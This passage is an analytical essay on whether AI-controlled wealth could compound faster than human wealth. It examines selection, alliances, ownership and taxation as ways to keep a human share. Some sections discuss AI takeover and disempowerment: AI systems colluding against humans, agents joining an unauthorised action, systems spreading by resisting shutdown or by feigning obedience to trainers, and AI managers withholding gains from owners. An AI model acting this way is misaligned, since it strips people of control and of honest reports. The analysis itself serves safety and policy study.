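| 0 | 50% | 20% | 99% |
| 10 | 88% | 27.6% | 98% |
| 20 | 98% | 29.6% | 96% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 30% | 57% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 30% | 0.9% |

The growth gap widens from zero to almost 10 points within twenty years, so an economist who measured it only at the start would see no reason for concern.

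Human owners also grow richer at different rates, mainly because some save more than others, so selection raises their average growth rate too. The gap between the AI and human averages widens only while growth rates vary more among AI systems than among human owners. In the long run, the gap equals the growth rate of the fastest-growing AI system minus that of the fastest-growing human owner, regardless of the starting averages.

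Modest goals in most AI systems are also less reassuring because selection favors the systems that grow fastest. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably. But suppose that 99% of AI-controlled resources belong to systems with modest aims, and 1% to systems that reinvest everything and therefore grow 10 percentage points a year faster. The ambitious systems would hold half of the total after 46 years. The human share therefore depends on whether anyone stops the few most ambitious systems, even if the typical system is content with little.

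However, the variance formula assumes that each system's growth rate stays constant. When those rates change, one must add their average change, as the Price equation, a general formula for selection, does. If land or energy runs short and every system's growth rate falls by two percentage points a year, average growth in the example falls from the start, even as the faster group takes over. Imitation has the opposite effect, because slower systems that copy the fastest one raise their growth to the top rate. Once all systems grow at that rate, selection cannot raise the average further until someone invents a faster way to grow.

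Any lasting difference in growth rates eventually gives the fastest system nearly everything, so competition alone does not keep power divided. Human companies often become slow and wasteful as they grow, but an AI company might avoid this by copying its best managers. A lasting balance among AI systems requires the laggards to keep catching up, which is another reason to watch how far behind open models are.

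### Does selection favour AI systems over humans?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues more broadly that natural selection would influence what kind of AI wins. Natural selection requires three conditions, none specific to biology: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three, because developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever sells. AI generations can also be short, so selection that takes thousands of years in animals might take a year or less in software.

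Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, by which he means that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can and occasionally has an extra, profitable option, so it tends to do better, and rivals copy it. A system that is hard to switch off, or that only appears useful, may spread for similar reasons. Less scrupulous developers could therefore outcompete those who build altruistic systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws heavily on this argument and concludes that people may struggle to keep control over an ecosystem of competing AIs in the long run.

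He argues from history that competition has already made AI harder to understand. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its designers could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself, was far stronger and far more opaque. But this example shows only that developers gave up transparency for performance. Commercial models have since become much better at following instructions, largely because customers selected for it.

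The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make the more general objection in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They compare the development of AI to domestication. Wolves evolved to compete with other wolves, but people bred dogs for traits such as obedience. They argue that selection by intelligent breeders need not produce selfishness, even when the breeders compete fiercely. However, they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

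Hendrycks would reply that breeders get what they want only if they can recognise it. Developers train AI systems by rewarding answers that people believe are right, so a system that knows more than its trainers can earn more reward by telling them what they expect to hear. A capable AI system might also fool people with pretended obedience for longer than a dog could. The protection domestication offers therefore depends on how well people can check AI systems and on whether they still decide which systems get more chips.

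AI systems can also spread without accumulating wealth. A model with a billion copies, all working for human customers, would be extremely successful in Hendrycks's sense without reducing the human share of wealth at all. His argument bears on the growth gap only if the traits that help AI systems spread also lead them to keep what they earn.

Hendrycks describes an optimistic scenario, which he considers highly improbable, in which a single trustworthy company dominates the market and shapes nearly all advanced AI. With little competition, there is little selection for selfishness, but everything depends on that company. Splitting the market among many rivals would remove that dependence but bring back the selection for selfishness.

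### Humans as allies

A different hope is that divided AI systems would need human help. Bales points out that if a system used force against people, they would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. These might be weaker than the attacker but would narrow the gap in capabilities. If no single system had a decisive advantage, humans could also ally with some systems against others. Force would then be risky for an AI system, and peaceful trade might serve its goals better.

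A balance of power can give a small party disproportionate influence. Suppose one group of AI systems holds 45% of all resources, a rival group also holds 45%, and humans hold 10%. If the side with more resources always wins a conflict, any two parties can defeat the third, so humans matter as much as either AI group. The same would be true if humans held only 2% and each AI group held 49%.

But humans keep this position only while their resources exceed the difference between the two AI groups. Suppose, starting from 45%, 45% and 10%, that one AI group grows one point a year faster than the other, while human resources grow five points a year slower than those of the slower group. After about 12 years, the larger AI group outweighs the other two parties combined. The smaller the human share becomes, the more exactly the AI groups must balance for humans to make a difference. (In a real conflict,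 superior weapons or planning could matter more than resources, and humans would probably have neither.)

An alliance also gives the AI ally resources and access that it can keep after the conflict. It can then renegotiate, and humans would have less to offer it once no rival remained. People would therefore benefit more from an alliance that prevented a conflict than from one that won it.

The two AI groups could also ally with each other. Bales notes that this depends on whether AI systems can reason well enough to cooperate, whether humans have anything to offer an alliance, and whether AI systems have better ways of cooperating with one another than with people. He says even systems with modest aims might sign a binding contract to take control together and use that control to pursue every member's goals, though he thinks this requires strong assumptions about what AI systems could do.

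Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect AI systems to side with each other. Cooperation based on exchanging favours lasts only while each side has favours to give, and he compares a far more capable AI's interest in working with humans to our interest in working with ravens. Evolution favours helping relatives when the benefit to them, multiplied by how closely related they are, exceeds what the helper loses, and AI systems resemble each other much more than they resemble us. People can maintain only 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, whereas AI systems might manage millions.

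AI systems still might not unite. Human countries have fought each other throughout history despite sharing a species, often with foreign allies, and two AI systems with similar designs can still compete for the same land. Some systems might also value human welfare for its own sake. Bales suggests that such systems could develop safeguards to protect people from the others, which would be more dependable than an alliance of convenience because humans would not have to stay useful.

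Direct evidence on cooperation among AI systems is limited. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined an unauthorised action. These agents all came from one company, so it is unclear whether rival companies' systems would cooperate as readily.

Even peaceful rivalry among AI systems could weaken the protection that trade gives humans. Trade can prevent war between two countries because each would lose a valuable partner. Bales cites Martin and colleagues (2008), who found that trade with many countries can make war more likely because no single partner is then very important. He infers that trade may protect humans best if there is only one advanced AI system, since many systems could trade with each other instead of with humans.

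### When rivals waste resources

Competition would slow the growth of AI systems most if they spent their income fighting each other. Hendrycks compares this to arms races in nature, in which claws, shells and toxins use up resources without leaving either side better off than its ancestors. He warns that continued selection could produce a world of AIs "locked in perpetual conflict".

A standard model of contests, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, gives a rough idea of the possible waste. Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its fraction of the total spending. If each spends the amount that is best for itself, then

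total spending = value of the prize × (n − 1)/n

Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90% of it.

Suppose AI systems would grow by 30% a year if they reinvested everything, while human wealth grows by 10%. If AI systems fought over their entire income, two rivals would still grow by 15%, but ten would grow by only 3%, and humans would outgrow them. However, AI systems probably could not seize all of each other's income. If they could fight over only a tenth of it, ten rivals would still grow by more than 27%.

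Conflict on the scale needed to close the gap would also give AI systems a strong reason to stop fighting. Ten rivals that waste 90% of their income could all become much richer by agreeing on how to divide what they are fighting over and enforcing the agreement. The waste lasts only if AI systems remain bad at making agreements or cannot trust each other to keep them. If they got better at making and keeping agreements, humans would lose both the benefit of the waste and, probably, their value as allies.

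Some rivalry may even speed up growth. An AI system at risk of being overtaken has reason to invest more of its income in chips and factories, and a company at the same risk has reason to hand more decisions to its AI.

People would find it hard to benefit from an open conflict among AI systems, because they live near the power stations and ports that rivals might attack. Unlike people killed in an attack, AI systems can be restored from backups kept in several places. If a war destroyed half of all AI wealth and half of all human wealth, the human share would initially be unchanged. But AI wealth, growing by 30% a year, would regain its former size in a little over two years, while human wealth, growing by 3%, would take 23.

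## Human ownership of AI capital

The simplest reply to the compounding argument is that people can own the AI systems. A shareholder in a company that grows by 30% a year gets richer by 30% a year, whether people or machines do the work. If humans own the models, chips, robots and factories, the growth of AI capital is growth in human wealth. But this assumes that human owners reinvest their earnings and get returns as high as anyone else's, and either assumption can fail even if humans own everything at the start.

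### Return minus consumption

Leaving aside wages and transfers, an owner's wealth grows at the rate of return minus the fraction of wealth the owner consumes each year. The growth gap therefore has two parts:

Δ = (AI return − human return) + (fraction humans consume − fraction AI systems consume)

In the earlier example of unequal saving, both sides held the same investments and earned 20% a year, but people spent a quarter of that, or 5% of their wealth, while AI systems spent nothing. That 5-point gap in growth would reduce the human share of wealth from 99% to half in 92 years. People might not notice, because their own wealth would still grow by 15% a year and double about every five years.

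In this example, people always consume the same fraction of their wealth, so someone who becomes a thousand times richer also spends a thousand times as much. The outcome is very different if spending grows even slightly more slowly than wealth. In the table, humans again start by spending 5% of their wealth, and only the growth of their spending varies.

| Yearly growth of human spending | Human share of wealth in the long run |
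|---|---|
| 0% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 98% |
| 14% | 94% |
| 15% (in step with wealth) | 0 |
| 16% | 0 (humans run out of wealth after about 40 years) |

(This is illustrative arithmetic, like the other examples in this section that carry no source.)

At 14%, people consume a shrinking fraction of their wealth, so the gap fades fast enough for its total to stay finite. Equal returns can therefore give humans a high floor if their spending grows more slowly than their wealth.

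*Capital in the 22nd Century* cites evidence that the rich save a larger fraction of their income than the poor, and adds that this pattern continues all the way up the income scale. If everyone became rich and behaved like today's rich, the fraction of income consumed would fall. But comparing rich and poor people at one moment doesn't show how a whole society behaves as it gets richer, because people spend partly to keep up with their neighbours, whose spending may also rise.

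### Why the most patient owner wins

*On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) examines Frank Ramsey's conjecture about households that differ only in patience, and therefore in how much they save. In the model, the most patient household eventually owns all the capital, and everyone else lives on wages.

Patience here means the yearly return someone needs to postpone consumption. Suppose one household needs 3% and all the others need 5%. While capital is scarce, it earns more than 5% and everybody saves. As capital accumulates, the return falls. Once it drops below 5%, the others consume more than their capital earns, while the patient household keeps saving until the return reaches 3%. If AI has also made human work worthless, the impatient households end up with neither capital nor wages.

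When machines can build more machines, the return on capital need not fall, and everyone's wealth can keep growing, but more patient people's wealth grows faster. People who get the same satisfaction from each doubling of their consumption do best by consuming a constant fraction of their wealth each year, equal to their rate of impatience. The people who consumed 5% a year in the first example may therefore have made no mistake, even though they would lose nearly their whole share of the world's wealth.

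In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht doubts that capital can accumulate forever, because fast progress makes machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want another 3% for waiting, accumulation can continue forever only if new machines always earn more than 33% a year, however many already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops and workers keep some share of income. This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share would reach zero, but ownership would still shift from impatient owners to the most patient household, because Becker's result applies to an economy in which total capital has stabilised.

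This result does not always hold. *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016) models people who become more patient as they get richer and who take each other's decisions into account. In the model, all of them keep some capital in the long run. Large owners have a reason to save less, because further saving lowers the return on all the capital they already own. This reason is weaker when extra capital barely lowers the return, as in an economy of self-replicating factories.

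### What markets reward besides patience

Investors also differ in how well they predict the future. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, examined the old claim that markets favour traders with accurate beliefs. In *The Market Organism* (2006), they combine accuracy and patience in a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − error of beliefs

The discount factor is the value today of one unit of consumption next year, so a factor of 0.95 means an impatience of about 5%. The error is the Kullback–Leibler distance between a trader's believed probabilities and the true ones, which is zero when the beliefs are exactly right. If a trader's index is lower than someone else's, that trader's consumption goes to zero over time.

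Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.95 and an AI fund with a discount factor of 0.99 bet every year on an event that has a 50% chance of happening. If the person knows the true chance, the fund can put it at 64% and still keep up because it is more patient. If the two are equally patient, but the fund knows the true chance and the person puts it at 60%, the person falls behind by about 2% a year. An AI fund that is both more patient and better informed would benefit from both effects.

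The theory assumes that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade a security for every possible outcome. Blume and Easley also assume that total resources are bounded, and warn that their conclusions may fail if resources grow too quickly, as many people expect to happen with AI. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, found a counterexample to one of their theorems on when a trader's share of wealth goes to zero. The index is therefore better evidence about which traits help an investor than about how an AI economy would end up.

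Even investors who learn well can see their share of wealth shrink toward zero. *Regret* is how much worse a learner has done than the best fixed strategy in hindsight. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that a learner's average regret and share of wealth can both go to zero. The finite-total test helps explain this, since a yearly shortfall that shrinks like 1/t still adds up to infinity.

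The growth of an investor's wealth also depends on how much risk they take. The Kelly rule is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which gives the fastest long-run growth. For a bet that pays even money and wins 60% of the time, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth each time, which makes wealth grow by about 2% per bet in the long run. If an investor stakes only 5%, their wealth grows by 0.9% per bet. If they stake half, they lose about 3% per bet in the long run, even though the average result of each bet is a gain.

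*SRB Measures For Certain Markov Processes* (2009) describes models in which, if all investors use fixed strategies and only one follows the Kelly rule, that investor comes to dominate the market. *Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition* (2018) also finds that surviving strategies resemble those that maximise growth. However, the Kelly rule requires knowing the true probabilities, and it may not suit every investor. Someone saving for retirement may sensibly prefer a smaller chance of ruin to a larger share of market wealth in the distant future.

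New arrivals can interrupt this process. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new people keep entering the market, so selection never finishes, and those who became rich by being right in the past set prices. But newcomers can compete only if they have something to invest. In a fully automated economy, a newborn human would have only what parents, donors or the state provided.

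### Who would inherit the earth

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect the people who "inherit the earth" to be those who start out richest, are most patient, invest in the most Kelly-like way, and can best commit themselves and their heirs to this behaviour. They have human dynasties and charitable trusts in mind, but the same traits matter in a contest between humans and AI systems.

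Humans would start with nearly all the wealth, which could raise their returns. Trammell and Patel note that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, probably because they could hire better managers and had a wider choice of investments. If size still added 5 percentage points to annual returns, that would offset consuming 5% of wealth each year. But human wealth is spread over billions of people, most of whom own very little, so the largest AI funds could each be bigger than almost any human investor's portfolio long before AI systems held most of the total wealth.

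AI systems probably have the advantage on the other items. They don't need to retire or support children, and Trammell and Patel expect that it may be much easier to get an AI to commit to a policy than to get a person to do so. People can bind their heirs with a trust that limits what each generation may spend, though few do.

In *Dos Capital*, his reply to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but lists several unstated ones. Humans must remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions in a world of much cleverer minds, and keep their property rights. He expects AIs to end up with all the capital if the law allows them to own any, because AIs instructed to seek the best returns would get them.

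Trammell and Patel assume that anyone with a given budget for investment advice can get the best AI advice available at that price. If they are right, human owners can earn the same returns as AI owners, and their wealth would grow at different rates only because they consume different amounts. If AI systems keep their best investment ideas for themselves, human owners fall behind even if they consume nothing.

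### Why human owners might earn less

Some of the fastest-growing companies are closed to ordinary investors. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. They attribute the rise mainly to technology and other intangible assets, which outsiders find hard to value and which can lose value if a company reveals too much about them. Only large investors can afford to investigate what such a company is worth. Greater inequality would keep more companies private, because a company gains little by going public if a few rich investors can supply all the money it wants.

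AI could also help small investors, by making companies easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool. Trammell and Patel leave open which effect will be stronger, but think the poor are unlikely ever to earn more than the rich.

Fees paid to AI managers would also reduce the human share of wealth. Suppose people earned the same return as AI systems and consumed nothing, but paid AI managers 1% of their wealth each year, which the managers reinvested. The human share would fall from 99% to half in about 68 years, because each fee adds to AI wealth as well as reducing human wealth. A fee of one fifth of profits would take 4 percentage points from a 20% annual return. Fees paid to human managers make their clients poorer but do not directly reduce the human share.

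Beren Millidge thinks the larger problem is that capital will change. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, he compares human owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet industrialists overtook them within one or two centuries. Owning land did not give the aristocrats a share in factories and railways, and their knowledge of farming didn't help them evaluate an investment in a steel mill.

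Millidge argues that nobody can invest in the whole economy, even today, so an aristocrat could not have sold land and bought a little of every new business. An index fund holds established public companies, while much of the growth comes from new firms that the fund cannot buy. A successful start-up may also need so little outside money that its founders keep most of the shares.

He adds that humans could not capture all the gains even if they owned all the capital and acted as a monopoly. Suppose an AI agent rents computing time for $100 and knows a use for it worth $120. The owner would have to know about that use to charge $120, so the agent keeps $20 and can invest it. Feudal landlords could take nearly everything their tenants produced because the yield of a field was predictable, whereas the returns to a new technology are unpredictable.

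If newcomers took just 1% of total ownership in each round of investment, established owners' share would halve after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners today probably capture less than half of new value. If newcomers took half of total ownership each round, established owners' share would fall below 1% after seven rounds.

The displacement of the aristocrats is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because the people who displaced them were human. When a fortune passes from an old family to a young founder, the human share of capital doesn't change. Millidge's argument therefore holds only if AI systems, and not just new companies, collect the gains. Millidge also treats the loss as one-way, but human investors could buy stakes in what the AI newcomers build, so the human share would fall only if humans lost more to AI systems than they regained through those investments.

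### Giving everyone a share

Ownership would not help most people much if they owned nothing to begin with. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and that 42% own no shares. Universal basic capital, a scheme that gives every person a share in capital itself, is meant to change this. Growiec and colleagues describe several versions:

- Garman (2025) proposes that large firms hand part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. To stop firms from escaping by moving abroad, the contribution could depend on their domestic sales.
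- Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose spreading shares in AI companies widely before the gains arrive, partly as insurance for people who don't know how AI will affect them.
- Roemer had already described a similar system of coupons and mutual funds in 1994.

Growiec and colleagues insist that people must not be able to sell their holdings of AI capital or accumulate more. Otherwise, people who needed cash would sell to those who could wait, and ownership would gradually shift to the most patient, as in Becker's model.

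In July 2025, the United States enacted a very small scheme with some of these features. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, American children born from 2025 to 2028 can each receive $1,000 in an account invested in funds that track American share indexes. They generally cannot withdraw the money before the year they turn 18, but from then on they can sell. The funds also leave out most private companies, so both weaknesses described above remain.

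A ban on sales does not by itself keep the human share constant. Suppose companies earn 20% a year and pay out a quarter of that, 5% of their value, as dividends. If people spend their dividends while AI funds use theirs to buy newly issued shares, human holdings grow by 15% and AI holdings by 20%, so the human share falls even though nobody has sold anything. Growiec and colleagues say one advantage of universal basic capital is that its payments automatically keep up with the growing capital stock, but this is true only if the scheme also receives its portion of every new share issue and every new company. A scheme would guarantee people at least 10% of all capital if it always owned a tenth of the total, but not if it only received a tenth of today's companies.

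### Changing who saves and who spends

Other proposals act directly on one of the two parts of the growth gap. They could close the gap in returns, but not the gap in consumption. To raise small investors' returns, Trammell and Patel suggest letting some banks invest deposits more freely, or using taxes and rules to encourage firms to go public. They also mention a 2025 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into one or a few publicly traded companies, which governments would regulate like utilities.

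Trammell and Patel discuss a minimum spending rate for the fastest savers, like the rule that American foundations must spend 5% of their assets each year. They call this minimum nearly meaningless if returns are many times higher, because a foundation that earns 20% still grows by 15%. However, it could matter a lot for the human share of capital. If humans also consume 5% and earn the same return, a 5% minimum for AI-controlled funds eliminates the gap in growth rates, however high the return is.

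The difficulty is defining what counts as spending. If one AI fund buys services from another, the money stays on the AI side. Trammell and Patel concede that some owners would spend on things close to investment, such as research. Mowshowitz objects that the rule could cause enormous waste, with owners using up resources only to meet the requirement. A rule that counted only purchases from humans or gifts to them would avoid both problems but would in effect be a transfer.

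A maximum spending rate for people keeps them from running down the wealth that they and their descendants will live on. Trammell and Patel compare it to public pensions, which people cannot withdraw while they are young. When returns are high, people recover from such a limit fairly quickly. Suppose people who earn 20% a year on their wealth cut their annual spending from 5% of it to 1%. They return to their old standard of living after about eight and a half years, and after 40 years they consume more than if they had never cut back. Their wealth grows 1 percentage point a year slower than that of AI funds that consume nothing, instead of 5 points slower. But someone without savings or other income could not get through the first eight years, so the limit would need to include a grant of capital or some other support.

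A public fund could reinvest most of its returns on everyone's behalf, take more risk than a family can afford, and buy stakes in private companies that small investors cannot reach. Growiec and colleagues mention schemes in which a government fund invests in AI companies and pays the returns to the population, much as Alaska's fund does with oil money. Whether such a fund kept up with AI funds would depend on its payout rule. If it always paid out 5% of its value, it would fall behind by 5 percentage points a year. It could keep up if it let its payouts grow more slowly than its assets.

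### Title without control

The leak that Millidge describes happens only if AI systems keep what they earn. If the law denies them property, as the Ohio bill would, the agent's $20 belongs to whoever owns the agent. Such laws could change more than how the human share is defined, because courts could order an AI's operator to hand over hidden gains.

Mowshowitz points out that a ban on AI systems owning property would make it very difficult for them to operate and trade. Others want to give them property rights, either for this practical reason or to give them a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz expects that AI systems with these rights would end up with all the capital, even if everyone respected human property.

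*How to Count AIs* proposes "A-corps", which lie between these positions. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, but identifiable humans would have to own it. Its owners would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could then act for the company and grant limited powers to other AIs. Delaware law, by contrast, requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be natural persons.

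The proposal is mainly about liability. AI systems need money and compute to achieve almost any goal, so an AI manager that could lose the company's assets in a lawsuit has a reason to obey the law. *How to Count AIs* also predicts that competition will eliminate A-corps that waste their resources. But fines deter such a manager only because it wants the assets for its own goals. That gives it an equally good reason to avoid paying dividends to the owner, and both reasons grow stronger the more it wants the assets.

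Millidge argues that owners already have little control over the companies they invest in, even though they could in principle dismiss a manager that kept too much. Managers know far more about the business, and an investor with small stakes in many companies has hardly any reason to watch one closely. Someone who owns a millionth of a company gains one dollar by preventing a million-dollar loss. With AI managers that think faster and run businesses no human fully understands, Millidge expects humans to lose practical control long before they lose their majority of the shares.

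Ownership figures might not reveal this. Suppose an AI manager reinvests all profits instead of paying dividends. On paper, its human shareholders consume nothing from the company, their wealth grows at the full rate of return, and their share of legal title doesn't fall. But they can get money out only by selling shares, and if AI-controlled funds are the main buyers, selling reduces the human share of title.

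## Taxing AI capital and redistributing the proceeds

Unlike a shareholder, a tax authority can demand payment from a company every year, whatever its managers prefer. Taxation could therefore support the human share even if AI systems reinvest everything and never stop outgrowing humans.

### How large the tax must be

Let the wealth tax rate, τ, be the fraction of AI-controlled wealth that governments take each year and pass to humans, and suppose that humans save all of it. Human wealth H and AI wealth A then change as follows:

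yearly change in H = g_H × H + τ × A

yearly change in A = (g_A − τ) × A

Here g_H and g_A are the growth rates before the tax, so the growth gap Δ is g_A − g_H. Together, the two equations give the change in the human share of wealth, h:

yearly change in h = (1 − h) × (τ − Δ × h)

The share falls while Δ × h is larger than τ and rises while it is smaller. It therefore settles at τ/Δ from any starting point, as long as τ is below Δ. If τ is equal to Δ or larger, the human share rises towards 100%. (This equation and the examples below that carry no source are illustrative calculations, not published results.)

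| Yearly tax on AI-controlled wealth | Floor with a 5% gap | With a 10% gap | With a 50% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 2% | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| 4% | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

A tax much smaller than the growth-rate gap can support a lasting human share of wealth. With a 5% gap and a 2% tax, humans who start with 99% of all wealth still hold 85% after a century and 48% after two. Without the tax, they would hold 40% after a century and 0.4% after two.

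But a wealth tax rate that works at today's growth rates would do little in a much faster economy. A tax on returns adjusts better. In the earlier example of unequal saving, people spend a quarter of their return, so the gap between the growth rates of AI and human wealth equals a quarter of the return. If humans save the proceeds, a 10% tax on AI systems' returns keeps the human share of wealth from falling below 40%, whether the return is 20% or 200%, because the tax grows in proportion to the gap.

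Governments could tax all wealth at the same rate and pay all the revenue to people, so they wouldn't necessarily have to decide whose wealth counts as AI-controlled. Humans as a group would get their own tax back, so the net transfer from the AI side would be the same as if only AI-controlled wealth were taxed at that rate. This would avoid many arguments about companies that humans own and AI systems run, though governments would still have to make sure the payments reach people.

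### What people do with the money

If people save only a fraction s of the proceeds, the floor becomes

h = s × τ / (Δ − (1 − s) × τ)

With a 2% tax on AI capital and a 5% gap in growth rates, the human share of wealth has a floor of 40% if people save all the proceeds and 25% if they save half. If they consume all the proceeds, there is no floor and the share keeps falling towards zero. The tax still slows the growth of AI wealth, so the human share takes 153 years to fall from 99% to 50%, compared with 92 years without the tax.

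People would still have an income. If wealth earns 20% a year and the tax takes 2% of wealth each year, their share of all income from wealth settles at 10%, even as their share of the wealth shrinks toward zero. They could live very well on this, but they would depend entirely on each year's payment.

The form of the payment matters as much as the tax rate. Growiec and colleagues point out that a capital tax that pays for a basic income leaves the ownership of capital unchanged, whereas universal basic capital changes it directly. They also warn that a fixed cash payment would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy. To remain significant, it would have to rise with capital income, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby for a slower increase.

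Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, discuss turning tax revenue into ownership stakes, for example through a sovereign wealth fund. Governments could also accept tax payments in shares and hold them for the population, which would make saving automatic. If they instead spent the revenue on services from AI-controlled companies, much of the money would return to the AI side.

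### Which taxes would last

Modern governments depend heavily on taxing wages. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a fraction of output, is

labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)

where ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when its after-tax reward falls. If labour's share of income drops to 5%, such a tax cannot raise more than 5% of output at any rate. It would also only move money from one group of humans to another. To support the human share, a tax must reach something that AI systems own, and that thing must keep earning a substantial part of all income.

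| Tax base | Does it keep up with AI-controlled wealth? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | No, if software becomes abundant | Sales between businesses would be exempt |
| Compute and robots | Yes, while hardware is the scarce input | Companies may build less or build elsewhere |
| Capital income | Yes | Deductions and profit shifting |
| Wealth | Yes | Valuing private companies, and flight |
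| Consumption | Only if AI systems' own spending counts | Misses everything they reinvest |
| Inheritance | No | AI systems need not have heirs |
| Land and other natural resources | Only if their share of income rises | Cannot raise more than their rent |

#### Tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* for taxing language models by the token. A company would pay a percentage surcharge at the point of sale, such as ten cents on each dollar of usage. The country where customers use the model would collect the tax, even if the model ran on chips elsewhere. Countries without leading AI companies would then get some of the revenue, and a company could not escape the tax by recording its profits in a tax haven.

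The cloud companies that run the models would do most of the enforcement. They already record how much compute their customers use, and would check from the outside whether an AI company had reported its tokens correctly. If this failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average usage, and as a last resort they would audit with access to the model itself. Rates would have to vary by model and language, because the same sentence can be split into different numbers of tokens. Irwin and colleagues rate seven possible taxes, using judgement rather than measurements, and find only the token tax to be based on usage, easy to audit and low in risk to innovation.

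The proposed token tax is intended for a period in which people are still the main consumers, and it exempts sales to businesses to avoid discouraging investment. If AI systems came to buy mostly from each other, most tokens would escape the tax. Even a broader tax on AI software would raise a shrinking share of total income in Growiec and colleagues' framework, where the share of income going to AI software falls toward zero. If that share fell from 10% to 0.1%, a 10% tax would raise 0.01% of all income instead of 1%.

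In the short run, a token tax might reduce inequality among humans more than a general capital tax would, because ownership of AI software is more concentrated. Growiec and colleagues add that this assumes owners don't manipulate the price of AI services to avoid the tax.

#### Consumption

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Taxes on consumption then become the main source of revenue. Sales taxes and value-added taxes already provide most of the system needed to collect them. Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that a 37.5% tax on top of consumer prices could replace all American taxes.

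A constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Korinek and Lockwood show that in an economy without wages, such a tax is equivalent to a one-time levy on existing wealth. A 100% consumption tax halves what people's wealth can buy, as a one-time 50% levy would. If the tax were high enough and the government divided the revenue equally, everyone could consume almost the same amount even if capital ownership were very unequal.

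Trammell and Patel observe in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that under a flat consumption tax, paid out in equal sums, capital still becomes completely concentrated in the long run, because the owners who save most keep outgrowing the rest. The tax could fail even sooner between humans and AI systems. If AI systems reinvested all their income, they would consume nothing and owe no tax, so people would pay the whole tax and receive it back.

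A progressive rate would help against rich humans who eventually spend their money. But Trammell and Patel note that if the state cannot commit to the tax, the rich may shift their spending to years with lower rates. An AI system without living costs could wait much longer than a person for a lower rate.

#### Harvesting AI capital

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems use a growing share of output for purposes that don't benefit people. The model for this stage has one AI entity that owns all the capital and spends some of it on its own goals. The government cannot tax that spending, but each year it takes a fraction of what remains and gives it to people to consume. A high tax lets people consume more now but leaves less capital to grow, which reduces what the government can distribute later.

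In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4% a year, however fast AI capital grows. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding but also makes future people richer and so less in need of extra money, and under the model's assumptions these two effects cancel. If extra consumption loses value more quickly as people get richer, the second effect is stronger, and Korinek and Lockwood get a tax rate of about 11% for capital that would grow by 20% a year.

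These rates maximise the value of human consumption over time, not the human share of wealth. People own nothing in the model, so their share is zero from the start. A government that followed the formula could therefore make its citizens as well off as possible while leaving them with no capital. If people instead saved the proceeds of a 4% tax, their share would have a floor of 80% with a 5% gap and 8% with a 50% gap.

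#### Hardware, profits and wealth

In Growiec and colleagues' framework, income ends up with hardware owners, so a tax on compute, robots or the income from them would keep its tax base, while a token tax would not. Growiec and colleagues also describe requiring companies to buy permits before building robots or compute. This works much like a capital tax but is harder to evade because the government collects the money before the hardware exists.

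Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save such taxes for the second stage, since taxing compute or robots earlier discourages useful investment. They suggest corporate taxes could eventually be the basis for taxing AI systems, because they already apply to non-human entities. But today's corporate taxes deliberately leave much of the return on new investment untaxed. Companies can deduct the falling value of their equipment and the interest on their debts, and if the law lets them write off equipment faster than it wears out, the tax can turn into a subsidy. An AI company that reinvested all its profits in chips, and could deduct their full cost at once, would report no taxable profit while its wealth grew rapidly.

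A wealth tax would apply to that growth. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive one, which takes a larger share of larger fortunes, to keep the ownership of capital widely distributed. It might also restrain the fastest-growing AI systems, which otherwise raise the average growth rate. However, an AI system could divide its holdings among thousands of companies to keep each one below the tax thresholds, so the law would have to treat companies under common control as one.

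#### Inheritance and land

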